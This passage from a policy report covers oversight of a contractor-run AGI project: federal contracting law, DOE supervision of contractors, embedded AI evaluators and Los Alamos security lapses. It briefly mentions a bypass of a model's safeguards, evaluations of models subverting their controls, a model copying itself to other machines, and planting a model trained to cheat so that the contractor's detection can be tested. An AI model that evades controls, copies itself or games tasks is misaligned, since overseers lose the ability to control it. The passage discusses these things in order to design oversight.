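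The letter also forbids contractor involvement so extensive, or a work product so close to the agency's final one, that it would "effectively preempt" the officials' decision, even if officials approve the work. To prevent this, the agency needs enough trained employees to judge the work independently. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy concluded that where time pressure or working conditions would keep officials from giving real approval, having government employees do the work "may be the only way" to keep control.

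Agencies can also supervise too closely. Federal rules generally forbid an agency from directing a contractor's employees as if they were its own staff unless a statute allows it. If an agency would have to supervise them that closely to keep control of a function, it should not contract out the function.

Two other categories fall between reserved work and ordinary work. One consists of functions "closely associated" with inherently governmental ones, such as drafting policy options, inspecting, giving officials legal advice and helping to evaluate another contractor. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for this work, and must watch a contractor more closely if they hire one.

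A "critical function" is one the agency needs to carry out and control its mission. Contractors may perform critical functions if the agency has enough expertise to manage them and could continue the work, in-house or with another company, if the contractor defaulted. Training frontier models would be a critical function for an AGI agency almost by definition. An FFRDC may do work in either category, but even its special relationship with the agency does not allow it to perform inherently governmental functions.

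About 30,000 people sent the office a form letter asking it to reserve both categories for federal employees too. The office kept the narrower definition. If it had agreed, the policy would probably have ruled out contractor-run AGI development, along with much of the work at Los Alamos.

### What the 2025 and 2026 rewrite changed

The rewrite of the acquisition rules has so far left the doctrine nearly intact. The interim text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation keeps the ban, the same 20 functions and the written determination, in plainer words. Virtually all agencies have adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would move the ban from subpart 7.5 to subpart 37.3, among the rules on service contracts. The council intends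 its plain-language edits to leave existing requirements unchanged.

The rewrite also leaves an old mismatch in place. In 2011 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy added several items to its own list, including combat and the final judgment of a contractor's performance, and planned to have the regulation amended to match. Neither the codified list nor the interim one includes combat. Both include the command of military forces, so the omission would matter mainly for a contractor who took part in an operation without commanding anyone.

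A proposed expiry rule could matter more in the long run. Any section of the regulation that no statute requires would lapse after a fixed period unless the council renewed it. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, from the law firm Schwabe, puts the period at four years, while Wiley puts it at five. Both firms say that a section would stay in force until the council removed it through rulemaking. Congress wrote the FAIR Act's definition for lists of government work, and the general ban on contracting rests largely on regulation and policy, so a future council could decide that no statute requires at least part of the ban.

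### The constitutional limit on private power

The Constitution sets a separate limit, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, on giving government power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Congress then passed a new law under which industry boards proposed minimum coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in 1940 because the boards worked under the commission.

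The latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit company estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate that telecommunications carriers pay. The Court upheld the arrangement 6 to 3 because the company was subordinate to the FCC, which kept the final say, even though the company's figures take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine exists as a separate rule.

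The law is less clear on how much power the agency must keep. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against a private authority that wrote safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could check the rules only for consistency with the statute. Congress then let the commission change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the law. By the same reasoning, federal oversight of an AGI contractor would probably be easier to defend in court if the agency could rewrite the contractor's proposals as well as check them against a standard.

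Most of an AGI contractor's work would probably never raise this problem, because a company that trains a model on government computers, under government orders, regulates nobody. But if the project took control of scarce chips under the Defense Production Act and the contractor's own experts chose which rival labs lost their supply, the arrangement would look a lot like *Carter Coal*.

### How the weapons program divides the work

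Contractor employees already make critical technical judgments in the nuclear weapons program. President Clinton ordered a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, after the United States had stopped explosive nuclear testing, and Congress wrote it into law in 2002. The directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, all of whom work for contractors, assess whether the weapons their laboratories are responsible for are safe and reliable. They must also advise whether the country needs an explosive test to resolve any problem. Each director has a "red team" of experts, some from other laboratories, to challenge the findings.

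The directors can advise that a test is necessary, but they can't order one. They report to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who must send each report to the President unchanged but can attach their own comments and conclusions. The head of US Strategic Command, the military officer who oversees the nuclear forces, provides a separate assessment, and the President then forwards the whole set to Congress.

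Presidents can't check the physics themselves, so they rely heavily on the laboratory directors, but not on the director of a single laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads and can criticize each other's work, and Strategic Command has its own reasons to want weapons that work. The two laboratories are less independent than they appear, since the University of California has a stake in the companies that run both. Even so, a president has several sources of advice, while most plans for a single AGI project would provide only one.

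A similar but more routine division applies to safety decisions at hazardous nuclear buildings. The contractor analyzes what could go wrong and proposes safety limits, and the Energy Department approves them. The contractor can then make changes on its own within what the department has approved, but it must go back to the department with anything that raises a new safety question. This fits the policy letter's discretion test well, because officials set the range of choices and the contractor works within it.

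### Sorting the decisions in an AGI project

Neither the acquisition rules nor the policy letter mentions AI training, so the classifications below are this report's analysis. They assume a contractor-run project on a government-owned site.

| Decision | Likely status | Main reason | What the contractor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Reserved for the largest runs; open for routine experiments | A very large run commits the government to a course of action | Design all runs; start smaller ones within approved limits |
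| Accepting a safety case | Reserved | Officials must accept or reject a contractor's work | Run the tests and write the case |
| Setting a model's rules of conduct | Reserved if the model acts for an agency | The rules would amount to agency policy | Draft options; train the model to follow the approved rules |
| Giving the model to the military | Reserved | Officials control federal property and military operations | Install and maintain the model |
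| Releasing the weights | Reserved if the government owns them; otherwise uncertain | Officials must keep ultimate control of federal property | Assess the risks and recommend |
| Shutting the model down | Open in an emergency; reserved for restarting and permanent deletion | An emergency stop can follow limits that officials set in advance | Stop the model at once and report it |

Training runs are hard to classify because labs start them all the time, and an agency that approved every one would be running the lab. The contract could require federal approval for runs above a certain amount of computing, the kind of threshold the Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses. Engineers would then have a reason to stay just under the limit, or to make a model more capable through additional training after the approved run. The limit would need to count all the computing that went into a model, including that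 later training.

A model's rules of conduct would cover, for example, which requests it refuses and whose instructions it follows when two users disagree. An official could approve a complete set of these rules and still have little influence over how the model behaves. Engineers turn written rules into behavior by choosing examples, deciding which answers to reward and fixing whatever goes wrong. Many of those choices involve value judgments that the rules don't cover. Officials would have better control if they also set tests of the finished model's behavior and had someone outside the contractor run them.

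Whether a contractor may decide to publish model weights could depend on who owns them, which most of the AGI plans leave open. If the government owned the weights, publishing them would dispose of federal property, which is plainly not the contractor's decision. If the company kept title, the part of the definition about federal property would no longer apply. Officials could still argue that a release would affect national interests or the safety of private people, but a contract clause forbidding release would be safer. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so officials would need to settle the question before any release.

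Giving a model to the military involves at least two decisions. The agency in charge would decide whether to hand it over, and commanders would decide how to use it. The contractor might try to limit those uses in advance, as Anthropic did with its model Claude before its dispute with the Pentagon, but only officials could accept the limits on the government's behalf. It is less clear whether a contractor's engineer may retrain a targeting model during a campaign. Maintenance is ordinary contractor work, but changing what the model classifies as a target comes close to making a military decision.

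An emergency shutdown is the clearest case for letting contractors act alone. The policy letter reserves some security work for officials but lets contractors defend themselves and others against an imminent threat. By the same reasoning, an engineer could stop a model that was copying itself to other machines. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan includes a power to stop training runs, and a contract could extend it to deployed models and require a federal decision to restart them. The contract would also have to account for shutdowns that cause harm, for example if a hospital or a military unit relied on the model.

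### When officials only sign

Suppose a contractor finishes the main phase of a training run and needs federal approval to continue. Its employees chose and ran the safety tests, decided which odd results were worth reporting, and wrote the safety case. The agency's reviewers have a week to read 400 pages while a computing cluster that costs millions of dollars a day sits idle. The official in charge can either sign or delay a project that the President wants finished, and she signs.

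On paper, a federal employee made the decision. Because officials had the authority to start and stop training, the forecasting workshop described earlier would have counted such a project as government-led if the government also acquired the finished model. The decision might still violate the policy letter, which requires final agency action to reflect "the independent conclusions of agency officials and not those of contractors." The contractor's experts had settled nearly everything before the official saw the file. But probably nobody would report a violation, because the signature was genuine and each step before it was ordinary contractor work.

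The usual reply is that giving expert advice is not the same as making a decision. The policy letter normally excludes advice and recommendations from its definition of inherently governmental work. Officials rely on specialists for work such as bridge inspections and drug trials, and a president who accepts a laboratory director's view of a warhead has still made a decision. The FCC won its case even though a private company did the estimating. If officials had to understand everything they approved, most technical work in government would stop, including work done by federal scientists.

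This is correct but incomplete. A high approval rate doesn't prove that officials sign whatever they are given, because contractors learn what an agency will reject and stop proposing it. But officials who rely on advice make the decision themselves only if they have some way to question it. The President can compare the directors' letters with one another and with the military's assessment. The official in the example has one safety case, written by the people who want to continue, and no practical way to test it. A second technical team outside the contractor, with its own access to the model and enough time to use it, would give her more control over the decision than another signature line would. How well the agency's own employees could fill that role depends on how many there are and how skilled they are.

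### The Fable 5 restriction

In the government's 2026 order on Fable 5, officials overrode a company's experts with little public explanation, which is the reverse of the usual worry. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive on June 12 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, and the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company turned off both models for every customer.

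Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's evidence isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger.

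US government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had tried to break the safeguards before launch. But the United States had no licensing system for such releases, so the testing didn't lead to a federal decision to approve or reject the model. When the concern arose later, there was no approval for officials to withdraw or for the company to cite. The Cairo Review considers the technical merits less important than who may release, delay, restrict or modify a frontier model, which it finds unclear. It also suggests that cloud companies could become "quasi-regulators," since Amazon's reported warning seems to have led to the order.

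The order did not breach the doctrine of inherently governmental functions, because Fable 5 was a private product and restricting exports is a sovereign power that only officials may use. But no procedure specified which official decides, on what evidence, or how a company can contest the decision. In a contractor-run project, the contract could specify much of this. It could name the official who approves a release and the one who can suspend it, require written reasons (classified if necessary), and set a deadline for reviewing the suspension. If the government owned the model, it could also withdraw the model directly instead of using export law, which in this case led to a shutdown for American customers too.

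### Who can enforce the line

The doctrine depends mostly on agencies policing themselves. The official who wants the contract, or a colleague, usually determines that the work isn't inherently governmental. If an agency later finds a contractor doing reserved work, the policy letter requires it to tighten its oversight or bring the work in-house, if necessary by ending part of the contract or letting an option lapse. An AGI agency that had never employed people who could train a frontier model would find it very hard to bring that work in-house.

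The Office of Management and Budget can correct an agency's classification, but it answers to the same president as the agency. Presidents can also change a classification themselves. In 2000, President Clinton declared air traffic control an inherently governmental function by executive order, and in 2002 President George W. Bush deleted that phrase from the order, although the controllers' work had not changed.

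Courts seldom get involved. The policy letter expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Someone who sues on another basis must show a concrete injury, and a general fear that a contractor has too much influence over a dangerous technology probably wouldn't qualify. A rival lab that lost its chips to a contractor's decision would have a much better constitutional claim. Export orders are even harder to challenge, because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the usual court review of agency action.

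A bid protest, in which a company challenges how an agency is awarding a contract, is a weak check on what agencies contract out. Only actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest can bring one, and Schwabe found that the proposed rewrite keeps that requirement. A losing bidder wants the contract for itself, so it has little reason to argue that no contractor may do the work. Such protests have still occurred, and in 2006 GAO rejected one from a man who argued that the Army could not hire private armed guards in Iraq. The FAIR Act also lets companies and federal employees' unions contest an agency's list of commercial activities, but the agency itself hears the challenge and the appeal.

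Congress has stronger tools. It can hold hearings, ask GAO to investigate, or refuse to fund a contract that gives the contractor too much authority. It can also set rules for particular decisions by law, as it did when it required the laboratory directors' reports to reach the President unchanged. A statute for an AGI project could name the official who must approve each major training run or release, require an independent technical opinion first, and give someone outside the agency the right to sue if neither happened.

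## How the agency supervises the contractor

Officials can question a contractor's advice only if they know what is happening at the site. At an Energy Department site, most of that information comes from the contractor's employees, who record problems as they find them. It passes through the contractor's managers to federal staff at the site, then to a program office at headquarters and occasionally to the Secretary. Each level has to leave most of it out. One cleanup contractor at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, recorded 2,734 issues in fiscal 2024.

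### The field office

The first federal employees in this chain work in the field office at the site. Its contracting officer has the legal authority to change the contract and direct the contractor on the government's behalf. Its technically trained facility representatives each cover particular hazardous buildings. They watch the work, talk to the people doing it and can stop it if they see a serious danger. Other specialists review subjects such as fire protection, nuclear safety and cybersecurity.

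Many of the department's standing orders have an attachment that lists what contractors must do, and it binds a contractor once it is in the contract. Order 226.1B, on oversight, requires federal staff to monitor daily operations, carry out formal assessments, and judge how well the contractor finds and fixes its own problems.

GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of how this works. It covers three contracts at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos, which belong to the Office of Environmental Management, the department's cleanup arm. These are not M&O contracts, but the same order applies to M&O contractors.

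### Contractor assurance systems

A contractor assurance system is the set of procedures a contractor uses to check its own performance. Order 226.1B requires the system to include self-assessments that cover the most dangerous work, a way to record and rank problems, prompt reports to the contracting officer, and a process for learning from mistakes. It must also include performance measures that allow comparison with other organizations, and a method for testing whether the system works. The contractor designs the system and submits a description for federal approval, typically within 60 to 180 days of winning the contract.

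When a technician finds a problem, such as a door to a restricted area that doesn't lock, contractor staff enter it in a database and grade its significance. A minor problem may need only a repair, while a serious one calls for an analysis of the cause. The field office can use these records to decide where to send its own people, and can inspect less often where the contractor's system works well. At nuclear facilities, federal staff must still check the safety controls themselves, even if the system appears to work well.

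This is a sensible way to use a small federal staff, because thousands of contractor employees will notice more than a few dozen inspectors would. But the approach depends on knowing whether the contractor's system works, and GAO found that neither the department nor its cleanup office had defined an "effective" system. The Hanford and Idaho field offices had declared their contractors' systems effective anyway, and GAO could not tell how they had reached that conclusion. The Hanford contractor later reviewed 33 of its most significant issues and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them.

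The Los Alamos field office did not reach a conclusion. A 2023 review commissioned by the cleanup contractor, N3B, found that employees were reluctant to enter problems in the system for recording them and that managers pressed staff to grade problems as minor. In Idaho, the contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months, some involving people who weren't wearing the badges that measure radiation exposure. An Idaho official saw this as an example of the system exposing a trend. GAO noted that it could equally count against the system, because the trend was found only after 15 events.

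Three cleanup contracts can't represent the whole department, but its Office of Enterprise Assessments looked more broadly in 2024. It examined about 4,000 issues at nine sites and concluded that contractors had handled a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had filed hundreds of nuclear safety violations and shortfalls under headings such as "suggestions," and as a result fixed them late or not at all.

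Contractors have a reason to grade problems too low, since a higher grade means more work and more federal attention. Officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in showing favorable numbers and may filter out unfavorable ones. However, one field office supervised both a contractor that graded some problems too low and another that graded some too high.

### What headquarters doesn't hear

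The Idaho contractor reported its radiological events to a departmental tracking system, and the field office included them in a quarterly report that it said it sent to headquarters. But when GAO asked, headquarters officials didn't know about them. Nobody had obviously failed to report the events, yet the people responsible for spotting dangers across all the sites could not have warned the Secretary.

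Cleanup headquarters tracked 64 issues across all its sites in 2024 and 2025, and none came from Idaho. Officials could not explain how they had chosen the issues, except to cite agency priorities and a "proper mix." Sites are also hard to compare because they grade problems on different scales. In Idaho, the contractor uses five levels of significance and the field office uses three. The Hanford field office, which supervises several contractors, introduced common terms in 2022 and can now follow trends across those contractors.

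Headquarters is supposed to assess how well the field offices supervise contractors. It drew up no schedule for these assessments from 2020 to 2023, and it has not carried out the schedules it has drawn up since. Instead, it has sent some of its staff to help short-staffed field offices.

### How few supervisors there are

In fiscal 2022, NNSA had roughly 33 contractor employees for each federal employee. That ratio counts federal staff at headquarters, so the ratio at the sites is higher. In February 2025, the Energy Department dismissed about 300 NNSA employees and reversed most of the dismissals within days. During the government shutdown that October, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work.

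The cleanup office has been losing staff for longer. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, GAO reported in May 2026 that the office's staff had fallen by 33 percent from fiscal 2023 through 2025, with vacancy rates as high as 45 percent. The office's contractors employ more than 25,000 people. If that number stayed about the same, the number of contractor employees for each remaining official to oversee rose by about half.

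Officials at the cleanup office expect to rely more on contractors' assurance systems because they have fewer staff. Auditors have advised nearly the opposite. GAO warned in 2004 that NNSA's plan to rely on contractors' self-assessments might be premature without enough suitably skilled federal staff. In 2015, GAO found that NNSA still had not determined whether it had enough qualified people to use the contractors' information. An agency needs expertise to judge when it can safely inspect less, and staff cuts reduce that expertise as well as the number of inspections.

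Supervisors may also hold back because they fear accusations of meddling. NNSA told the National Research Council that it managed the laboratories with "eyes on and hands off," although laboratory staff complained that it increasingly dictated their tasks. Before protesters broke into the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in 2012, federal staff there did take a hands-off approach. Officials who let a problem pass can usually blame the contractor, but they are plainly responsible for the delay if they stop work.

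Subcontractors are even harder to supervise. Defense One (2022) reported GAO's finding that three of seven NNSA contractors said they had no contractual duty to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although NNSA required it. In an AGI project, a similar misunderstanding about who oversees the company maintaining the computing cluster could expose the model weights.

### Checks from outside the chain

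The Office of Enterprise Assessments belongs to the Energy Department but does not run programs or set policy, so it has less reason to defend them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a separate agency that covers safety at defense nuclear sites. In 2022 its staff found that the department relied on contractors' assurance systems without enough documented evidence that the systems worked. The department agreed that it needed better criteria, but in January 2026 officials at cleanup headquarters knew of no concrete steps to develop them.

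The department's Inspector General audits spending and investigates fraud. Inside Government Contracts (2023), a law firm's blog, reports that the office sharply criticized the department's apparent reluctance to share large amounts of agency and contractor data for fraud detection. GAO reports to Congress and can examine all of these bodies, but it works slowly. It began its audit of the assurance systems in the fall of 2024 and published it in August 2026, a period in which an AGI contractor could train several generations of models.

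### When contractors audited their own costs

Because M&O contractors are paid without first submitting invoices, the main financial check on them is the yearly audit of the costs they certify. Until 1994, the Inspector General did these audits with help from accounting firms. GAO had criticized the audits as late and incomplete, and the department responded with the Cooperative Audit Strategy, which assigned them to the contractors' internal auditors. The Inspector General kept only a limited review role.

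In the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Transition to Independent Audits of Management and Operating Contractors’ Annual Statements* (2021), Inspector General Teri Donaldson called for an end to contractors hiring, paying and supervising their own auditors. Her office documented that audit executives' personal bonuses at the Livermore, Idaho and Oak Ridge laboratories depended on the contractor's award fee. She called this a "fox-guarding-the-henhouse problem." An internal auditor at an ordinary company helps protect the employer's own money, but the money at a national laboratory belongs to the government.

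The internal auditors also followed their profession's standards, which are less strict about independence than GAO's. Donaldson's lawyers concluded that federal law had required GAO's standards and that no other federal agency used different standards for these audits. Her criticism also applied to her own office, since an earlier inspector general had approved the strategy. The Naval Reactors program, which shares the department's contract model, had opted out of the strategy and used federal auditors, so independent audits were possible.

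In 2021 the Inspector General set up a division to audit contractors' costs. The office first estimated that the work would cost $18.7 million a year but later said it needed $43.7 million, ExecutiveGov reported. The higher figure is about 0.12 percent of the $36.7 billion that the department committed to M&O contracts in fiscal 2023. In 2025 GAO recommended that the office work out the full cost of the alternatives before choosing one, and the office agreed.

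Delayed audits can prevent the government from recovering improper payments. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), GAO found in 2019 that more than $3 billion in subcontract costs had not received the required audits. Some of those costs were already past the six-year limit for recovery.

### Protection for contractor employees who speak up

A contractor employee can report a problem without going through the chain of supervision. The main federal statute protects reports of dangers to public health or safety, gross mismanagement or waste, and violations of law related to the contract. For this protection, the employee must tell someone on the statute's list, which excludes journalists but includes members of Congress, inspectors general, GAO, federal officials who oversee the contract, and company managers responsible for investigating misconduct.

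An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order the contractor to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. If the agency denies relief or has not acted after 210 days, the employee can sue. The Energy Department has its own program, which also protects contractor employees who refuse work they reasonably fear would cause serious injury. An engineer who refused to continue a dangerous training run might qualify.

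In 2016, GAO found that the department seldom enforced these protections. It had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. In 2013, it had decided it lacked the authority to enforce part of its policy on nuclear safety complaints, although it had enforced that part before. It relied on contractors to assess whether their own employees felt free to raise concerns. It also had not clearly defined what counted as evidence of a "chilled" workplace, where people are afraid to speak up, so it was difficult to penalize a contractor for creating one.

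Fear of retaliation also weakens the assurance system, because an employee who is afraid to complain to an inspector general may be just as reluctant to record a problem in a company database. The main statute against retaliation does not cover work for intelligence agencies, which have separate rules, so a contractor's employees might have weaker protection if such an agency ran an AGI project.

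### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two frontier labs let outsiders work inside the company in a role somewhat like that of an agency's field office. One of them, Anthropic, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

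The four groups at OpenAI have narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's alignment tests and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work. Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

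| Assessor | Access | Publication | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Its own assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; METR may say whether a redaction is justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models and training records | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential evidence; anything based on employee conversations that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
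| METR at OpenAI | Models and monitoring records from one training run | Its own findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | One report, on released models only | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work proceeds | Confidential information |

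Even the most generous of these terms can leave readers unable to check the result. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also declined to give a House of Commons committee the full version. In a letter from the company's UK office, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

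At OpenAI, the main dispute so far is over access. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted safety researchers who thought the program fell far short of that. In early December, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

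*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that it has no authority the company couldn't revoke. The last objection is the most serious because more staff or stricter conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't resolve it. A bank, by contrast, can't revoke its examiners' authority. Still, both companies accepted these assessors without any law requiring it, and the assessors probably know more about frontier models than most federal supervisors would.

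Neither METR nor Transluce took payment for its work, apart from computing and similar support. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

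### What an AGI field office would need

A federal field office would need a right of access that the contractor could not narrow or withdraw. The contract could guarantee access to every model, including those the contractor used only internally, and name an official to settle disputes within days. Redactions could keep secrets from the public and rival companies, but the Secretary and the responsible committees of Congress would need the full findings. The office would also need the power to stop work, similar to the facility representative's.

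Supervising AI could be easier than supervising a nuclear site in one respect, because training and testing software can automatically record what it does. At a nuclear site, someone has to notice a missing radiation badge and decide to report it. In a government-owned data center, the software's records could go straight to federal computers before contractor staff sorted or graded them. There would be too many records for people to read, so the field office would probably need AI to analyze them. METR used computing credit from Anthropic mainly for data analysis. The field office would be safer using another developer's models, in case the contractor's models missed or concealed something.

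At NNSA's ratio, an AGI project with 3,300 contractor employees would have about 100 federal staff, including headquarters, but they would be of limited use if few of them could judge a training run. The agency could itself hire groups such as METR and Apollo to provide the missing expertise. It would still need enough experts of its own to notice if those groups became too friendly with the contractor.

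The office could also test the contractor's assurance system directly, which would avoid the cleanup program's trouble with the word "effective". In a closed test environment, federal staff could secretly plant known faults, such as a model trained to cheat on certain tasks or a gap in the access controls. They could then record how many the contractor found, how seriously it graded them, and how long it took to inform the Secretary.

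## Security failures at Los Alamos and Y-12

Between 1999 and 2012, a series of security failures occurred at Los Alamos and at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Most of the failures led to official inquiries, so it is possible to trace who was formally responsible, who already knew about the weakness, and who faced the consequences. The Los Alamos cases are the closer precedent for an AGI project because they mostly involved computer files rather than nuclear material.

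The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until June 2006. John Browne, the laboratory's director, told Congress in his *Prepared Statement of Dr. John C. Browne* (2000) that the Department of Energy (DOE) wrote the security rules, provided the money and audited the results, while the university put the rules into practice. "If resources do not match requirements, DOE sets the priorities," he wrote. Under that arrangement, the university and the department each had some grounds to blame the other for almost any security failure.

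### The Wen Ho Lee case

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, worked on the computer programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In the mid-1990s the FBI began looking for someone who might have given China information about the W88 warhead, and came to suspect him. The university fired him in March 1999 at the Energy Department's urging. Agents who then searched his office found evidence of a different security breach, in which Lee had copied a large collection of weapons programs and data from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one, and from there to portable tapes. The agents never found several of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed.

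The government had suspected Lee for years without limiting his access. In 1997 the FBI's director told Energy Department officials that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave that access in place, but Lee kept it until December 1998. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science and Security at Risk* describes him as one of the department's "own employees," although the university employed him. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson recommended discipline for three current and former laboratory employees but had no power to fine the university. Later in 1999, Congress authorized civil penalties for mishandling classified information, and in 2005 the department issued its rules for imposing them.

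In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, none of them espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, while the case against him weakened. An FBI agent admitted giving the court inaccurate testimony about Lee's behavior, and weapons scientists disputed how sensitive the files were. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker released him with an apology, saying that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation." In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid about $1.6 million to settle Lee's lawsuit over leaks of his personal information.

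The spying theory had failed, but Lee had still taken a library of weapons software, and no one had stopped him. President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former senator Warren Rudman, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. The panel reviewed about 115 earlier investigations and reports, which had raised many of the same problems for two decades.

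Richardson also ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make it physically impossible to move classified files to unclassified systems. He wanted strict controls on the ports that someone could use to download files, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The three laboratories under the department's Albuquerque office received the order, but neither the department nor NNSA made it permanent policy.

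### The missing hard drives

In May 2000 Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives that held information on American and foreign weapon designs. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables terrorist nuclear devices. On May 7, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, team members noticed that the drives were missing from their vault. John Browne, the laboratory's director, did not hear about it until June 1. On June 16 searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, in a room they had already checked repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. An official familiar with the case thought someone had been too frightened to come forward and had dropped them there.

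Baker and Hamilton (2000), two former members of Congress, reviewed the episode for the president. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, they could not say whether anyone had stolen the drives or what had happened to them while they were missing. There was little evidence of where the drives had been. The Wall Street Journal (2000) reported that dozens of people could take them out of the vault without leaving any record.

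This gap resulted partly from federal policy. Browne testified that the government had stopped requiring sites to track individual secret weapons documents in 1992 to save money, and that Los Alamos had followed by 1993 "after some debate." Federal auditors also rated the laboratory's security "Satisfactory," the highest of three grades, at the end of 1999. A few months later, the department's inspector general alleged that laboratory managers had manipulated some of their own security ratings to look better. Browne said nobody could validate the allegation. Rudman complained in Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) that his panel's report had received too little attention because of infighting at the department.

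The Chicago Tribune (2000) reported that six laboratory officials were suspended, and that officials linked the suspensions to the three-week delay in reporting the loss up the chain of command. Baker and Hamilton wanted clearer lines of command and a clearer statement of the university's responsibility. They also wanted the department to drop its "zero tolerance" policy on information security, so that employees could report a mistake without fearing excessive punishment. Browne had set a goal of zero violations himself, but he too warned that fear would stop people from reporting. His laboratory had recorded about 40 security incidents a year, most of them minor and reported by the staff involved, and he said he would be suspicious of a much lower number.

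The laboratory began logging everyone who entered or left its vaults and putting bar codes on portable storage devices that held secret weapons data. It also cut the number of people who could enter the surrounding work area unescorted from about 1,300 to 600.

### Two disks that never existed

Better inventories work only if people keep them honestly. Los Alamos lost track of ten classified disks in December 2003 and another item the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disk Is Missing at Arms Lab*. On July 7, 2004, staff reported two more disks missing. A week later a laser partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Director Peter Nanos suspended nearly all work at the laboratory on July 16.

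Investigators eventually found that the two disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for disks that nobody then created, and employees later falsified records to hide the error. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that two employees lost their jobs over an inventory sheet that was signed although no inventory had been done. Without the false sheet, the laboratory might have quickly discovered that the disks did not exist.

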